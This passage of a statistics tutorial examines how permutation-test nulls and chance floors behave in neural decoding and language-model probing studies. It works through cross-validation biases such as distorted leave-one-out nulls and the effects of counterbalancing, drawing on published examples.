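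Mean accuracy was 51.9% for sensors over the centre of the head, in a seven-second window and the band of fast sleep spindles. The null distribution, pooled over participants, had a mean of 48.7% and a standard deviation of 7.6 points. This is somewhat wider than the binomial formula predicts, since independent guesses on 58 trials would have a standard deviation of 6.6 points. Part of the excess may come from pooling people with different numbers of trials. The difference between real and null accuracy had a *p*-value of 0.030 before correction for multiple tests, and none of the results survived correction.

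Even the uncorrected result depends on a null mean below 50%. Measured from 50%, an accuracy of 51.9% is only about one and a half standard errors above chance. Lai and colleagues balanced the folds using the real labels and then reused those folds for every shuffle. Alve did the same in the early analysis of wrist-sensor data, which lowered the null mean there and may have done so here. Rerunning the whole analysis captures the most variation of the three procedures, but only if the rerun includes rebuilding the folds.

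In *From pronounced to imagined*, Alonso-Vázquez, Mendoza-Montoya and colleagues (2025) calculated the chance floor in two ways. Their 24 participants imagined saying five Spanish words, 40 times each, and a small neural network learned to identify the word from the EEG. For a pair of words, with 80 trials, the binomial formula gave a floor of 58.75%. They also shuffled the training labels 500 times, trained a new network on each version and scored it on the true test labels. The 95th percentile of those scores was 64.10%. For all five words, with 200 trials, the binomial floor was 24.50% and the shuffled-label floor was 26.05%.

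For word pairs, the two thresholds differed by more than five points, enough to change whether a result counted as above chance. Networks trained only on imagined speech distinguished "no" from "agua" (water) with a mean accuracy of 62.5%, which is above the binomial threshold but below the shuffled-label one. Alonso-Vázquez and colleagues used the stricter shuffled-label threshold throughout. It may be higher because a network trained on shuffled labels can by luck learn part of the real difference between two words, or its reverse, which spreads out the null scores.

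Shuffling only the training labels is a valid test when there is one fixed training set and one fixed test set. If the labels are unrelated to the recordings, the real training labels are another random arrangement, and the usual ranking argument applies. In cross-validation, each trial is used for both training and testing. After shuffling, its label may be wrong in training but is still correct in testing, so the shuffle does not correspond to any single relabelling of the data. The resulting null may still be a good approximation, but it is no longer guaranteed to be exact.

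In *Dual-format attentional template during preparation in human visual cortex*, an fMRI study of how people prepare to judge one of two tilted patterns, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) also shuffled only the training labels. They used a linear classifier to predict which tilt a person was preparing for and retrained it on shuffled labels 1,000 times for each person and brain region. They then averaged the null distributions of 20 people into a single distribution of 1,000 values. The group's mean accuracy had to exceed the 95th percentile of this distribution to count as above chance.

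This averaging avoids the mismatch in Mari and colleagues' study. Each person had about 144 usable trials. If the guesses were independent, the floor would be about 57% for one person but only about 51.5% for an average over 20. Chen and colleagues could therefore detect a small effect that most people shared. Alonso-Vázquez and colleagues instead compared their group's accuracies with the floor for one person, which made their group test very conservative.

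Shuffling only the test labels is by far the fastest procedure. Fakorede, Alkhameys and colleagues (2025) chose it for that reason in *Neural evidence for attentional resource allocation to postural control using brain-body imaging*. They trained classifiers to tell from the EEG whether a person was sitting or standing while listening to tones. Their main analysis covered 89 people at every time point, with three folds and 100 repetitions, which comes to between six and seven million classifiers for the real labels alone. Retraining for 1,000 draws would have meant training billions of classifiers. Instead, they compared the existing predictions with shuffled labels, and found that decoding was above chance from 100 to 800 milliseconds after the tone.

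Such a null shows how often fixed predictions would match the labels by luck, but not how training could produce a high score without a brain response to the tones. People sat and stood in separate recordings, and Fakorede and colleagues had to discard 14.6% of the standing trials because of artefacts, compared with 3.4% of the sitting trials. Any remaining difference in movement or electrode contact would help the classifier. Retraining on freely shuffled labels would not expose this problem either, because the experiment's design links these differences to the labels.

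### A decoder for imagined digits

Shuffling the test labels works best with a large, separate test set. Kwon, Somaiya and colleagues (2026) published a data set with one in *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding*. They recorded MEG from one man while he looked at digits from zero to nine and silently repeated their names. He completed 12,000 trials in 12 runs. They used ten runs for training, one for choosing between models, and the last for testing, which had 100 trials per digit. Keeping whole runs together prevented a decoder from using slow drift to match neighbouring trials.

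The decoder was a neural network with one hidden layer. Kwon and colleagues tried seven sizes, trained each from ten random starting points and chose the size with the best accuracy on the eleventh run. For the significance test, they picked one typical network of the ten. It correctly identified 226 of the 1,000 test digits (22.6%), while guessing would give 10%.

They then held the network's 1,000 predictions fixed and shuffled the test labels 100,000 times. The median null score was 10.0%, the 99th percentile was 12.2%, and the lowest accuracy with a *p*-value below 0.01 was 12.3%. No shuffle reached the network's 22.6%, so the *p*-value was 1/100,001, the smallest possible with 100,000 shuffles.

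The binomial formula gives almost the same threshold. With 1,000 guesses and ten classes, guessing gives 100 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9.5. The smallest *k* for which the probability of *k* or fewer correct answers reaches 99% is 123, or 12.3%. But the probability of guessing 123 or more correctly is 1.04%, so the threshold under the formula is 124, one more than with the shuffles. Sampling error in the 100,000 draws is large enough to explain the difference. The shuffles also differ slightly from independent guesses because the number of trials per digit is fixed, and the null distribution becomes a little narrower if the network predicts some digits more often than others.

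This close agreement is expected. The test run is separate from the training data and the predictions are fixed, so comparing them with shuffled labels is nearly the same as guessing independently. The binomial test is valid under these conditions, and the shuffles mainly confirm it. The observed 226 correct answers are about 13 standard deviations above the number expected by chance, so the result is not in doubt under either method.

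However, the result shows only that one fitted network's predictions for the last run are related to the digits. Every draw used the same network, so the null distribution does not measure how much accuracy would vary if someone trained the decoder again.

Mean test accuracy across the ten starting points was 22.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so a decoder with an unlucky start would still score far above 12.3%. But all ten networks learned from the same 10,000 trials, so their agreement does not show how well a decoder would do with newly recorded training data or with another person. With a separate test run, networks retrained on shuffled labels should score close to 10%, but Kwon and colleagues' permutation test did not measure this.

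These tests can't show which brain activity the network used. The digit stayed on the screen for the first 750 milliseconds of every trial, while the man repeated its name to himself. The most informative moment came 242 milliseconds after the digit appeared, with smaller peaks at about 100 and 170 milliseconds that Kwon and colleagues link to visual processing. Some of the 22.6% may come from seeing the digit rather than imagining its name.

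## One shuffle or many: a sentiment probe on Gemma

Kwon and colleagues tested their digit decoder on 1,000 trials and shuffled the labels 100,000 times. A small probing project may have a few dozen test examples and a single shuffle, so its control result can be far from chance. For example, Leung (2026) trained linear probes to read sentiment from Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google, and described the work in an informal June blog post, *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*. The post's main argument is sound, but one of its control figures is odd.

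### Two probes that reach 100%

Leung trained a separate logistic regression probe at each of 27 points in the network, using activations averaged over the prompt. The first point was the input embedding (layer 0), the list of numbers that represents each word piece before any layer has processed it.

The plain-sentiment experiment used positive and negative adjectives in fixed templates, with 144 prompts for training and 48 held out. No held-out adjective appeared in training. The probe labelled every held-out prompt correctly at layer 0, and accuracy stayed at 1.000 until the deepest layers, where it dipped to 0.96–0.98. Leung's explanation is that words such as "glorious" and "wonderful" are already neighbours in the embedding, so a probe trained on one can classify the other.

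For the negation experiment, Leung chose a label that no single word gives away. "Wonderful" and "not terrible" count as positive, "terrible" and "not wonderful" as negative. A weighted sum over the words cannot get all four right. Let *w*, *t* and *n* be the weights of "wonderful", "terrible" and "not", let *c* be a constant, and let a sum above zero mean positive. Then the probe would need

*w* + *c* > 0 and *t* + *n* + *c* > 0,

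*t* + *c* < 0 and *w* + *n* + *c* < 0.

Adding the two inequalities in the first line gives *w* + *t* + *n* + 2*c* > 0. Adding the two in the second line gives *w* + *t* + *n* + 2*c* < 0, a contradiction. The average embedding of a prompt encodes little more than which words it contains, so a linear probe at layer 0 should fail.

With 192 training prompts and 64 held out, the probe's accuracy was 0.500 at layer 0, then 0.59, 0.64, 0.56, 0.73, 0.88, 0.97 and 0.98 across layers 1 to 7, and 1.000 at layer 8.

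Leung concludes that the network did not have to build plain sentiment, because a probe could read it before any layer had run, whereas the combination of adjective and negation became readable only as the layers processed the prompt. This argument compares accuracies on the real labels at different depths, so it doesn't depend on a shuffle. Plain sentiment was clearly readable, since random guessing would get all 48 answers right with a probability of only 1 in 2<sup>48</sup>. Leung also warns that the curves show where a property becomes readable, not which parts of the network compute it.

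### A control well below chance

Leung also retrained the probes on shuffled labels and reported selectivity, the real accuracy minus the control accuracy. In the plain-sentiment experiment, selectivity peaked at 0.73 in layer 3. Leung took this as evidence that the probe was not fitting noise.

The post does not give the control's accuracy, but it can be calculated from the other two figures. (Leung did not do this calculation or the others below on the Gemma results.) Real accuracy at layer 3 was 1.000, so the control must have scored about 0.27, or 13 of 48. For 48 independent guesses the binomial standard deviation is 0.072, so the control was 3.2 standard deviations below 0.5. Guessing would score that low about once in 1,000 tries.

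A low control score makes selectivity look better. If the control had scored 0.50, as expected from guessing between two balanced classes, selectivity would have been 0.50 instead of 0.73. Even a perfect probe can't exceed 0.50 unless its control does worse than guessing. The other 0.23 comes from the control's below-chance score and doesn't measure how well Gemma represents sentiment.

The location of the peak is just as uninformative. Real accuracy was 1.000 at nearly every layer, so selectivity was 1 minus the control accuracy, and it peaked where the control happened to be lowest. Choosing the lowest of 27 controls helps to explain the low score, but the score is still unusual. If the controls were independent, the chance of at least one getting 13 or fewer right would be about 3%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the true chance is probably smaller.

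Leung does not say how many shuffles the control used or whether the test labels were shuffled along with the training labels, and both affect how to interpret the 0.27.

### How a control can stray so far

Suppose a probe has a single feature equal to the true label, +1 for positive prompts and −1 for negative ones. If we shuffle the 144 training labels and leave the 48 test labels alone, the feature correlates with the training labels only by chance. If that correlation is even slightly positive, the probe learns to answer "positive" when the feature is +1. The feature still equals the true label in the test set, so the probe gets all 48 test prompts right. If the correlation is even slightly negative, the probe learns the reverse rule and gets all 48 wrong.

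In about 13% of shuffles the correlation is exactly zero, and the probe gives the same answer to everything and scores 0.5. The remaining 87% split evenly between 0 and 1. The mean of this null distribution is 0.5, and its spread is

√(0.87 × 0.5<sup>2</sup>) ≈ 0.47.

The null is centred exactly on chance, but most of its draws score 0 or 1, so it is nearly useless for a significance test. A probe trained on the real labels scores 1.000, but so do 43% of the shuffles, which makes its *p*-value about 0.43. Shuffling the test labels too would cut the spread to about 0.07, and no draw would come near 1.000.

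A real layer has many features, and their chance correlations weaken the effect. Suppose a layer has 12 independent features of equal strength, one of which is the true label, and the probe weights each feature by its correlation with the shuffled training labels. The standard deviation of the score on 48 test prompts is then about 0.14, so a score of 0.27 is only 1.6 standard deviations below the mean. With 100 such features, the standard deviation is about 0.08, close to the binomial figure. Leung's prompts were adjectives in fixed templates, so they differed in few ways, and sentiment may well have been one of the strongest differences.

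*MVPANI*, a toolkit for decoding brain images, also shuffles only the training labels. *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026), which probes image-generating diffusion models, shuffles both the training and held-out labels.

Repeated templates could also have widened the null. If the same adjective appears in several prompts, a probe that gets one of them wrong will probably get the others wrong too, and 48 prompts then carry less information than 48 independent guesses. A common approximation for the effective number is

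*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *m* is the number of prompts per adjective and *ρ* is the correlation between the probe's successes on two prompts with the same adjective. Leung does not report how many templates there were. With four prompts per adjective and a correlation of 0.5, the 48 prompts would be worth about 19. The spread would be 0.114, and the control would lie two spreads below 0.5.

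Both mechanisms are only possible causes, and they could act together. Both also require true labels in the test set. If Leung shuffled the test labels prompt by prompt, two prompts with the same adjective no longer shared a label, and the spread would have been about 0.07 whatever the probe had learned. The remaining explanations would then be a very unlucky draw or a fault that lowers the whole null distribution.

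A single shuffle that scores 0.27 cannot show whether the analysis is sound. The score could easily come from a null centred at 0.50 with a spread of 0.14, in which case the control is sound and the draw was unlucky. It could also easily come from a null centred at 0.30 with a spread of 0.05, in which case something is wrong with the analysis. A few more shuffles would distinguish the two, because only the first null would yield some scores well above 0.5.

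### What repeated shuffles add

If *K* independent shuffles have a spread of *s*, the standard error of their mean is *s* / √*K*. The table gives this error for three nulls: one with the binomial spread for 48 prompts, the 12-feature example and the one-feature example.

| Shuffles (*K*) | Error of the mean, spread 0.072 | Error of the mean, spread 0.14 | Error of the mean, spread 0.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
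| 1 | 0.072 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.063 | 0.210 |
| 20 | 0.016 | 0.031 | 0.105 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.047 |

Repeated shuffles also let you estimate the spread of the null distribution, which is impossible with one shuffle. If that distribution is roughly bell-shaped, the estimate is typically off by about 35% with five shuffles, 16% with 20 and 7% with 100.

Using many shuffles also makes selectivity more precise. If there is no effect, the real score and a single control each have spread *s*, so their difference has spread √2 × *s* if they are independent. For 48 prompts that is 0.102, whereas comparing the real score directly with 0.5 gives a spread of 0.072. Subtracting one shuffled run therefore makes the result less precise. Subtracting the mean of 20 shuffles instead lowers the spread to 0.074, which removes almost all the added noise.

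Extra shuffles take little compute in a study like Leung's. The activations do not depend on the labels, so the language model has to process each prompt only once. A hundred shuffles at all 27 points would mean fitting 2,700 small logistic regressions. Leung's companion code reproduces both accuracy curves, by default on synthetic data.

Averaging over more shuffles makes the estimated mean more precise but does not narrow the null distribution. A real result is one score from one set of labels, so it has to be judged against the spread of that distribution.

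Confusing the standard deviation of the shuffled scores with the standard error of their mean can make a weak result look very strong. Zare used REVE, the pretrained EEG network, to distinguish Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia, with one averaged recording per participant. The real AUROC was 0.670. A hundred shuffles had a mean of 0.517 and a standard deviation of 0.106, so the real score was 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. Nine shuffles scored at least as high, giving a *p*-value of 0.099. Dividing the same difference by the standard error, 0.0106, would have given a figure above 14. With 10,000 shuffles that figure would have passed 140, but the *p*-value would still have been about 0.1.

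The same caution applies to the early layers in Leung's negation experiment. With 64 held-out prompts, the binomial spread is 0.0625.

| Layer | Accuracy | Correct of 64 | Spreads above 0.5 | Probability of guessing at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 38 | 1.50 | 8% |
| 2 | 0.64 | 41 | 2.25 | 1.7% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 36 | 1.00 | 19% |
| 4 | 0.73 | 47 | 3.75 | 0.01% |

The evidence that the combined property is readable at layers 1 to 3 is weak, although Leung describes layers 1 to 8 as the region where the network makes it readable. Only layer 2 would pass a test at 0.05, and it would fail after a correction for testing 27 points. The three results also come from the same 64 prompts, so they are not independent evidence. The drop from 0.64 to 0.56 is a difference of five prompts and does not need to be explained by what layer 3 does.

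The rise is clear by layer 4 if the prompts are independent. If shared adjectives and templates reduced the effective number of prompts by the same proportion as in the example above, the spread would be about 0.10, and layer 4 would be only 2.4 spreads above chance. Layer 5, at 0.88, would still be nearly four spreads above chance. The property clearly becomes readable between the embedding and layer 8, but the curve does not show exactly where the rise begins.

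More shuffles also cannot fix a null that leaves out part of the analysis. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a language model saw a benchmark's questions in training, compared two nulls in simulations with no effect. Keeping the fitted probe and resampling the test items gave false positives in 3.0 to 8.7% of runs, depending on the setting. Shuffling the labels and refitting the probe kept the rate between 2.0 and 2.5%.

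The baseline also has to use as much data as the real analysis, because a probe's accuracy depends on the number of examples. When *Excess Separability* estimated its baseline from half as many items as the comparison, the false positive rate was 21.7%, compared with 6.7% when the numbers were equal.

### Testing whether a null is centred

The error of the mean does have a proper use, which is to check the centring of the null:

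*z* = (null mean − expected score) / (*s* / √*K*).

If the null is centred and *K* is reasonably large, *z* lies between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time. A value far outside that range means the null isn't centred where the researcher expected.

When this test is applied to Leung's control, the result depends on the number of shuffles. If 0.27 came from one shuffle, *z* is −3.2 with the binomial spread, −1.6 with a spread of 0.14 and about −0.5 with a spread of 0.47, and one shuffle is not enough to estimate the spread. If 0.27 was the mean of 20 shuffles, the three values become about −14, −7 and −2.2. If it was the mean of 100, chance would not plausibly explain the low score, whatever the spread. Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so a null centred at 0.5 cannot have a spread above 0.5. The standard error of the mean would therefore be at most 0.05, and the control would lie at least 4.6 standard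 errors below the expected score.

Zare reports the mean and spread of six nulls, each from 100 shuffles. These figures are enough to run the test on all six. BIOT is another pretrained EEG network. The expected AUROC is 0.5 throughout.

| Task and network | Null mean | Spread | Error of the mean | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizures, REVE | 0.502 | 0.010 | 0.0010 | 2.0 |
| Alzheimer's or healthy, BIOT | 0.503 | 0.073 | 0.0073 | 0.4 |
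| Alzheimer's or healthy, REVE | 0.507 | 0.114 | 0.0114 | 0.6 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia, BIOT | 0.498 | 0.090 | 0.0090 | −0.2 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia, REVE | 0.517 | 0.106 | 0.0106 | 1.6 |
| All three groups, REVE | 0.490 | 0.068 | 0.0068 | −1.5 |

The mean of 0.517 is compatible with 0.5 because its spread is so wide, although it looks the worst of the six. The seizure null has the largest *z*, but its mean is only 0.002 from 0.5. Its *z* is sensitive to rounding, since an unrounded mean anywhere from 0.5015 to 0.5025 would give a *z* between 1.5 and 2.5. Among six sound nulls, at least one would reach a *z* of 2 in either direction about a quarter of the time. Even if the 0.002 offset were not due to chance, it would be too small to matter in practice for a real score of 0.793.

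The seizure null distribution is much narrower because Zare shuffled the labels of thousands of short EEG segments within patients, whereas the dementia tasks had only one label per participant to shuffle.

The formula also gives the number of shuffles needed to detect an offset of a given size. Alve's early null for the wrist-sensor data was about 0.03 below 0.5. An offset of that size is two standard errors from the expected score after about 23 shuffles if the spread is 0.072, or about 45 if it is 0.10. With five shuffles or fewer, it would usually go undetected.

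A null distribution that isn't centred on 0.5 can also be informative. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017) deals with health data with many records per person. It shuffles the diagnoses between people, so that all of a person's records share one label, and then splits the records at random into training and test sets. A classifier that recognises individuals can match a test record to the same person's training records and repeat their label, even though the label is now meaningless. This moves the null mean away from 0.5, and the size of the shift is an informal sign of how much the classifier relies on identity.

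The expected score in the formula can differ from theoretical chance. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small sequence models on three tasks and probed each layer for the quantity the model had to track. In Parity, this was whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. In Dyck, it was the current nesting depth in a string of brackets, with 11 possible values. In *S*<sub>3</sub>, it was the result of a sequence of rearrangements of three items, with six possible values.

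For the control, Jiang moved the complete series of labels from one sequence to another and retrained the probes, using ten permutations across three separately trained copies of each model. Each label kept its position, so a probe could still predict some labels from position alone. For instance, the depth after the first bracket is always 1. Jiang therefore compared the controls with the score achievable from position alone.

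| Task | Theoretical chance | Expected score from position | Range of control means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0.5000 | 0.5000 | 0.4980 to 0.5020 |
| Dyck | 0.0909 | 0.2423 | 0.2415 to 0.2432 |
| *S*<sub>3</sub> | 0.1667 | 0.1771 | 0.1747 to 0.1788 |

All three nulls are centred on the score expected from position. Testing the Dyck null against 1/11 would have made a sound control look badly faulty. The real probes reached 1.000 on Dyck and at least 0.9997 on Parity, so the conclusion that the models represent these quantities does not depend on the exact chance floor.

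Jiang's Parity controls lie within 0.002 of the expected score, while the control implied by Leung's selectivity is 0.23 away. Most of that difference could come from the amount of data. Jiang mentions 64,000 training positions for one of the Dyck probes and an 80/20 split of the sequences, which would leave about 16,000 positions for testing. If the Parity probes had as many, the binomial spread would be 0.004 and the standard error of a mean over ten shuffles about 0.0012. The control means furthest from 0.5 would then be 1.6 standard errors away, which is unremarkable among so many models and layers. With Leung's 48 test prompts, the same calculation gives a standard error of 0.023, so even a careful control could not have been nearly as precise.

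## Leave-one-out tests whose null is off centre

Jiang's control probes scored above theoretical chance because position alone predicts some of the labels. Cross-validation can also shift a null off centre through the way it divides the examples, even when nothing predicts the labels. Kohavi's *A Study of Cross-Validation and Bootstrap for Accuracy Estimation and Model Selection* (1995) showed this with a majority classifier, which ignores the features and always predicts the most common label in its training data.

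Suppose a classifier always predicts the more common label in its training data. A researcher tests it on 50 positive and 50 negative examples, leaving out one at a time and training on the rest. Leaving out a positive example leaves 49 positives and 50 negatives, so the classifier predicts "negative". Leaving out a negative example makes it predict "positive". It scores 0%, whereas random guessing would average 50%.

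Kohavi's main example was the iris dataset, which has 50 flowers from each of three species. A majority classifier should get a third right, but it scores 0% with leave-one-out. Every fold has the same score, so the standard deviation across folds is zero and the wrong estimate looks precise. Larger test sets reduce the problem but don't remove it. When Kohavi trained on a random two thirds of the flowers and tested on the rest, accuracy averaged 21.68% over 500 splits.

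The example matters for real classifiers because they, too, tend to predict the majority when the features are uninformative.

### The training mean moves against the held-out label

Austin, Pe’er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, prove that the effect occurs in every leave-one-out analysis. Let the *N* labels be 0 or 1, with mean *μ*. After example *j* is left out, the mean of the remaining labels is

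*μ*<sub>−*j*</sub> = (*Nμ* − *y<sub>j</sub>*) / (*N* − 1).

Since *N* and *μ* are fixed, the training mean depends only on the held-out label and falls when that label rises, so their correlation is exactly −1. With 50 examples of each class, the training mean is 49/99 (0.495) when the held-out example is positive and 50/99 (0.505) when it is negative.

To show how much information this leaks, Austin and colleagues built a dummy predictor that uses none of the features and outputs the negative of the training mean. In the example above, it outputs −0.495 for every positive and −0.505 for every negative, so every positive ranks higher and the AUROC is 1.00 on random labels. Without the minus sign, the AUROC is 0.

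A larger sample does not change this predictor's AUROC. The gap between the two training means is 1/(*N* − 1), so it shrinks from about 0.01 for 100 examples to 0.001 for 1,000, but AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, which stays the same.

Leaving out more examples at a time brings the dummy predictor's AUROC closer to 0.5. In simulations with 250 to 300 examples, it fell from 1.00 with one example left out to an average of 0.55 with 100 left out. With four left out, it was 0.76 for equal classes and 0.88 when one class made up 10% of the data. Holding out a positive always removes at least one positive from the training set. When positives make up 10% of the data, about 73% of held-out negatives are left out with three other negatives, compared with about 13% when classes are equal. The training mean therefore usually differs between held-out positives and held-out negatives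 when positives are rare.

### Why ordinary classifiers score below chance

An ordinary classifier resembles the dummy predictor without the minus sign, because its predictions move towards the training mean when the features are uninformative. Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, analysed this 18 years before Austin and colleagues, who do not cite them. Their explanation starts from Bayes' theorem for two classes:

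log [*P*(1 | *x*) / *P*(2 | *x*)] = log [*f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) / *f*<sub>2</sub>(*x*)] + log (*π*<sub>1</sub> / *π*<sub>2</sub>).

Here *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub> are the probabilities of the features *x* in each class, and *π*<sub>1</sub> and *π*<sub>2</sub> are the class shares in the training set. If the features carry no information about the class, the first term is zero and only the class shares determine how the examples rank. Holding out an example lowers its own class's share, so the ranking tends to be backwards. With a strong signal, the first term dominates and the bias nearly disappears.

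Austin and colleagues measured the effect on random data with 20 features. Logistic regression, a common choice for probes, had a mean AUROC of 0.23 (standard deviation 0.13). Random forests and a nearest-neighbour classifier both averaged 0.48. Much of the difference comes from *regularisation*, a penalty on large weights that pulls predictions towards the training mean. Logistic regression scored 0 with strong regularisation and 0.48 with the weakest. Parker and colleagues found no such bias in a classifier that assigns each example to the nearest class mean, because it ignores how common the classes are.

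The bias can therefore change which classifier looks best. Austin and colleagues used logistic regression to predict which melanoma patients would have complications from immunotherapy. Leave-one-out selected much weaker regularisation than a corrected version of the test, and its best AUROC was 0.817, compared with 0.845 for the corrected version.

Plain accuracy is biased mainly when the classes are nearly equal, since removing one example from a 70 to 30 split does not change which class is the majority. AUROC can be biased at any class balance if the researcher pools the predictions by ranking the test examples from all folds in one list. Parker and colleagues found pooled AUROCs below 0.3 on random data with ten folds. Calculating the AUROC within each fold and averaging the results avoids the bias, but this is impossible with leave-one-out because each fold has only one test example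 and so nothing to rank.

The usual remedy, stratified folds, keeps the class proportions in each fold as close as possible to those of the full data set. This works only if the numbers divide evenly. With 30 examples and ten folds, each fold has three, which cannot be split equally between two classes. Austin and colleagues left out five examples at a time and got a mean AUROC of 0.50 on random data when 20% or 40% of the examples were positive. At 10% or 30%, the AUROC was below 0.45.

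### Removing one more example

Austin and colleagues propose *rebalanced* leave-one-out, which removes a random training example with the opposite label for each held-out example. With 50 examples of each class, every classifier then trains on 49 positives and 49 negatives, so the training mean no longer depends on the held-out label. Parker and colleagues had proposed the same step under the name "balanced" leave-one-out.

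On random data, the dummy predictor's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.50. Logistic regression averaged 0.50 across a wide range of regularisation strengths, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The results on real data were more modest:

| Task | Classifier | AUROC, leave-one-out | AUROC, rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 public data sets (median) | Logistic regression | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| The same sets, reduced to two features (median) | Logistic regression | 0.73 | 0.77 |
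| Preterm birth from vaginal bacteria | Logistic regression | 0.692 | 0.697 |
| Complications of immunotherapy | Logistic regression | 0.817 | 0.833 |
| Chronic fatigue syndrome from blood tests | Gradient boosting | 0.818 | 0.824 |
| Chronic fatigue syndrome from blood tests | XGBoost | 0.796 | 0.817 |

The two features in the second row are the directions in which each data set varies most. The medians don't show how low some data sets scored. With two features, a quarter of the data sets had an AUROC of 0.06 or lower under leave-one-out, compared with 0.54 or lower after rebalancing. Rebalancing changed the results of the four published analyses by only 0.005 to 0.021, as expected where the signal is fairly strong.

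Rebalancing removes one training example per fold when one example is left out. Larger test sets can require removing more, and the supplement to the preprint, Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), describes a way to limit the loss. With 50 examples of each class and five left out at a time, removing an example of the opposite class for each one would leave 90 for training. If every test set has at least two examples of each class, only the fifth needs to be offset, and 94 remain. In regression, the labels are continuous and an exact match may not exist, so rebalancing reduces the bias but doesn't always remove it.

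The same supplement shows that training as usual and then subtracting the training mean from each prediction can create a false effect. A one-nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the most similar training example, so it predicts only 0 or 1, and many positives and negatives tie. Holding out a positive example lowers the training mean, so subtracting that mean breaks every tie in favour of the positive. On random labels with a share *π* of positives, the expected AUROC becomes about 1 − *π*(1 − *π*), which is 0.75 for equal classes and 0.91 when *π* is 0.1. Austin and colleagues found AUROCs above 0.5 in every simulation of this kind, and above 0.8 when the classes were very unequal.

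### A counterbalanced experiment that scores 0%

The problem can occur even when every fold has equal class sizes, because something else may be unbalanced. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with four scanning runs, each with one trial of condition A and one of condition B. Two runs use the order AB and two use BA. This standard precaution, called *counterbalancing*, is meant to cancel out any effect of order.

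Suppose the brain does not distinguish A from B, but the signal is always 10 in the first trial of a run and 20 in the second. Both conditions then have two readings of 10 and two of 20, so a *t*-test comparing their means correctly finds no difference.

A researcher trains a classifier on three runs and tests it on the fourth. If the held-out run is AB, the training set has one AB run and two BA runs. The readings for A are 10, 20 and 20, and those for B are 20, 10 and 10, so the classifier learns that high readings mean A. In the held-out run, A is 10 and B is 20, so both predictions are wrong. The same happens in every fold, and accuracy is 0%, because the order is counterbalanced across all four runs but not across any three of them.

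Görgen and colleagues confirmed the effect in fMRI data from 17 people with six runs each. They assigned the first and second trials to two made-up conditions, in one order for three runs and in the reverse order for the other three. Leave-one-run-out decoding was significantly below chance in parts of the brain. When they trained on two runs of each order and tested on the remaining two, the below-chance results disappeared.

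Scanning more people would not have helped, because each person's data contain the same bias and a larger group makes that bias more statistically significant. More runs per person bring accuracy closer to 50% in noisy data, but they also narrow the null distribution, so accuracy can stay significantly below chance.

### Running the same analysis on control data

A researcher who suspected an order effect might check the reaction times with a *t*-test. If people respond in 100 milliseconds on first trials and 200 on second trials, the *t*-test again finds no difference between conditions, and the check misses the cause. Görgen and colleagues therefore recommend putting control data through exactly the same analysis as the brain data. They call this the Same Analysis Approach and describe three kinds of input:

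- variables from the experimental design, such as condition, run number and trial number
- other measurements from the experiment, such as reaction times
- simulated data with no effect

These are the results for the four-run experiment:

| Input | Expected accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Condition (A = 1, B = 2) | 100% | 100% |
| Run number | 50% | 50% |
| Trial number within the run | 50% | 0% |
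| Reaction time | 50% | 0% |
| Random numbers | 50% on average | 50% on average |

The first row is a positive control, which confirms that the analysis would find a real difference. The trial number reveals the fault, but random numbers do not, because they have no order effect for the cross-validation to reverse. Researchers know the design variables in advance, so they can run most of these checks before scanning anyone.

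The approach can also test proposed remedies. One is to choose the order of each run at random. Accuracy on the trial number then averages 50% over many experiments, but in a single four-run experiment it is 0% (with probability 3/8), 75% (1/2) or 100% (1/8). The other is to keep the counterbalanced design and put one AB run and one BA run in every training set and every test set, which gives 50% every time.

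### A score above chance from random data

In the second example from Görgen and colleagues, the error is in the other direction. People pressed a button with the left hand 12 times per run and with the right hand three times. The researchers estimated one average brain response per hand and run, then trained a linear classifier to tell the hands apart. The classifier did better than chance across large parts of the brain within two seconds of the press, before the blood-oxygen response could have developed.

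The same analysis, run on 10,000 sets of random numbers, gave a significant group result at 0.05 in 33% of them. The cause was averaging over unequal numbers of presses, because the mean of three random values has twice the standard deviation of the mean of 12. A linear classifier can use this difference to score above chance even if both classes have the same centre. Suppose the narrower class has a standard deviation of 1, the wider class 2, and the boundary lies 1 above the centre. About 84% of the narrow class falls below the boundary and 31% of the wide class above it, so the balanced accuracy is 57.5%. With equal numbers of presses in each average, the false positive rate fell to 5.4%.

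### Whether shuffled labels reveal the bias

Görgen and colleagues do not report a permutation test for the four-run experiment, but their list of outcomes for random run orders gives the null distribution for one. Swapping the two labels within a run turns AB into BA and leaves the readings of 10 and 20 unchanged. The 16 ways to swap or keep the labels across four runs yield the same scores as the 16 possible run orders: 0% in six cases, 75% in eight and 100% in two.

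Free shuffling within runs hides the bias because the null distribution it produces has a mean of 50% and so passes a centring test. For one person, a real score of 0% looks unremarkable because six of the 16 shuffles also score 0%. In a large group, everyone would score 0% while the average of their null scores stayed near 50%, which could look like strong evidence of a real, reversed effect.

Only the six arrangements with two AB and two BA runs keep the design counterbalanced, and all six give 0% accuracy. A null restricted to them reveals the bias, but it has too few arrangements to test one person. Exchanging A and B in every run never changes the accuracy, so at least two of the six arrangements tie and the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/3. Six runs have 20 counterbalanced arrangements, so the minimum is 0.10, and eight runs have 70, so the minimum is 0.029.

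In the button-press example, it also matters whether the shuffle comes before or after the averaging. Shuffling the individual presses first, with 12 in one group and three in the other, would reproduce the fault in every draw, while shuffling the labels of the finished averages would mix the narrow and wide distributions and hide it.

### When a biased permutation test is still valid

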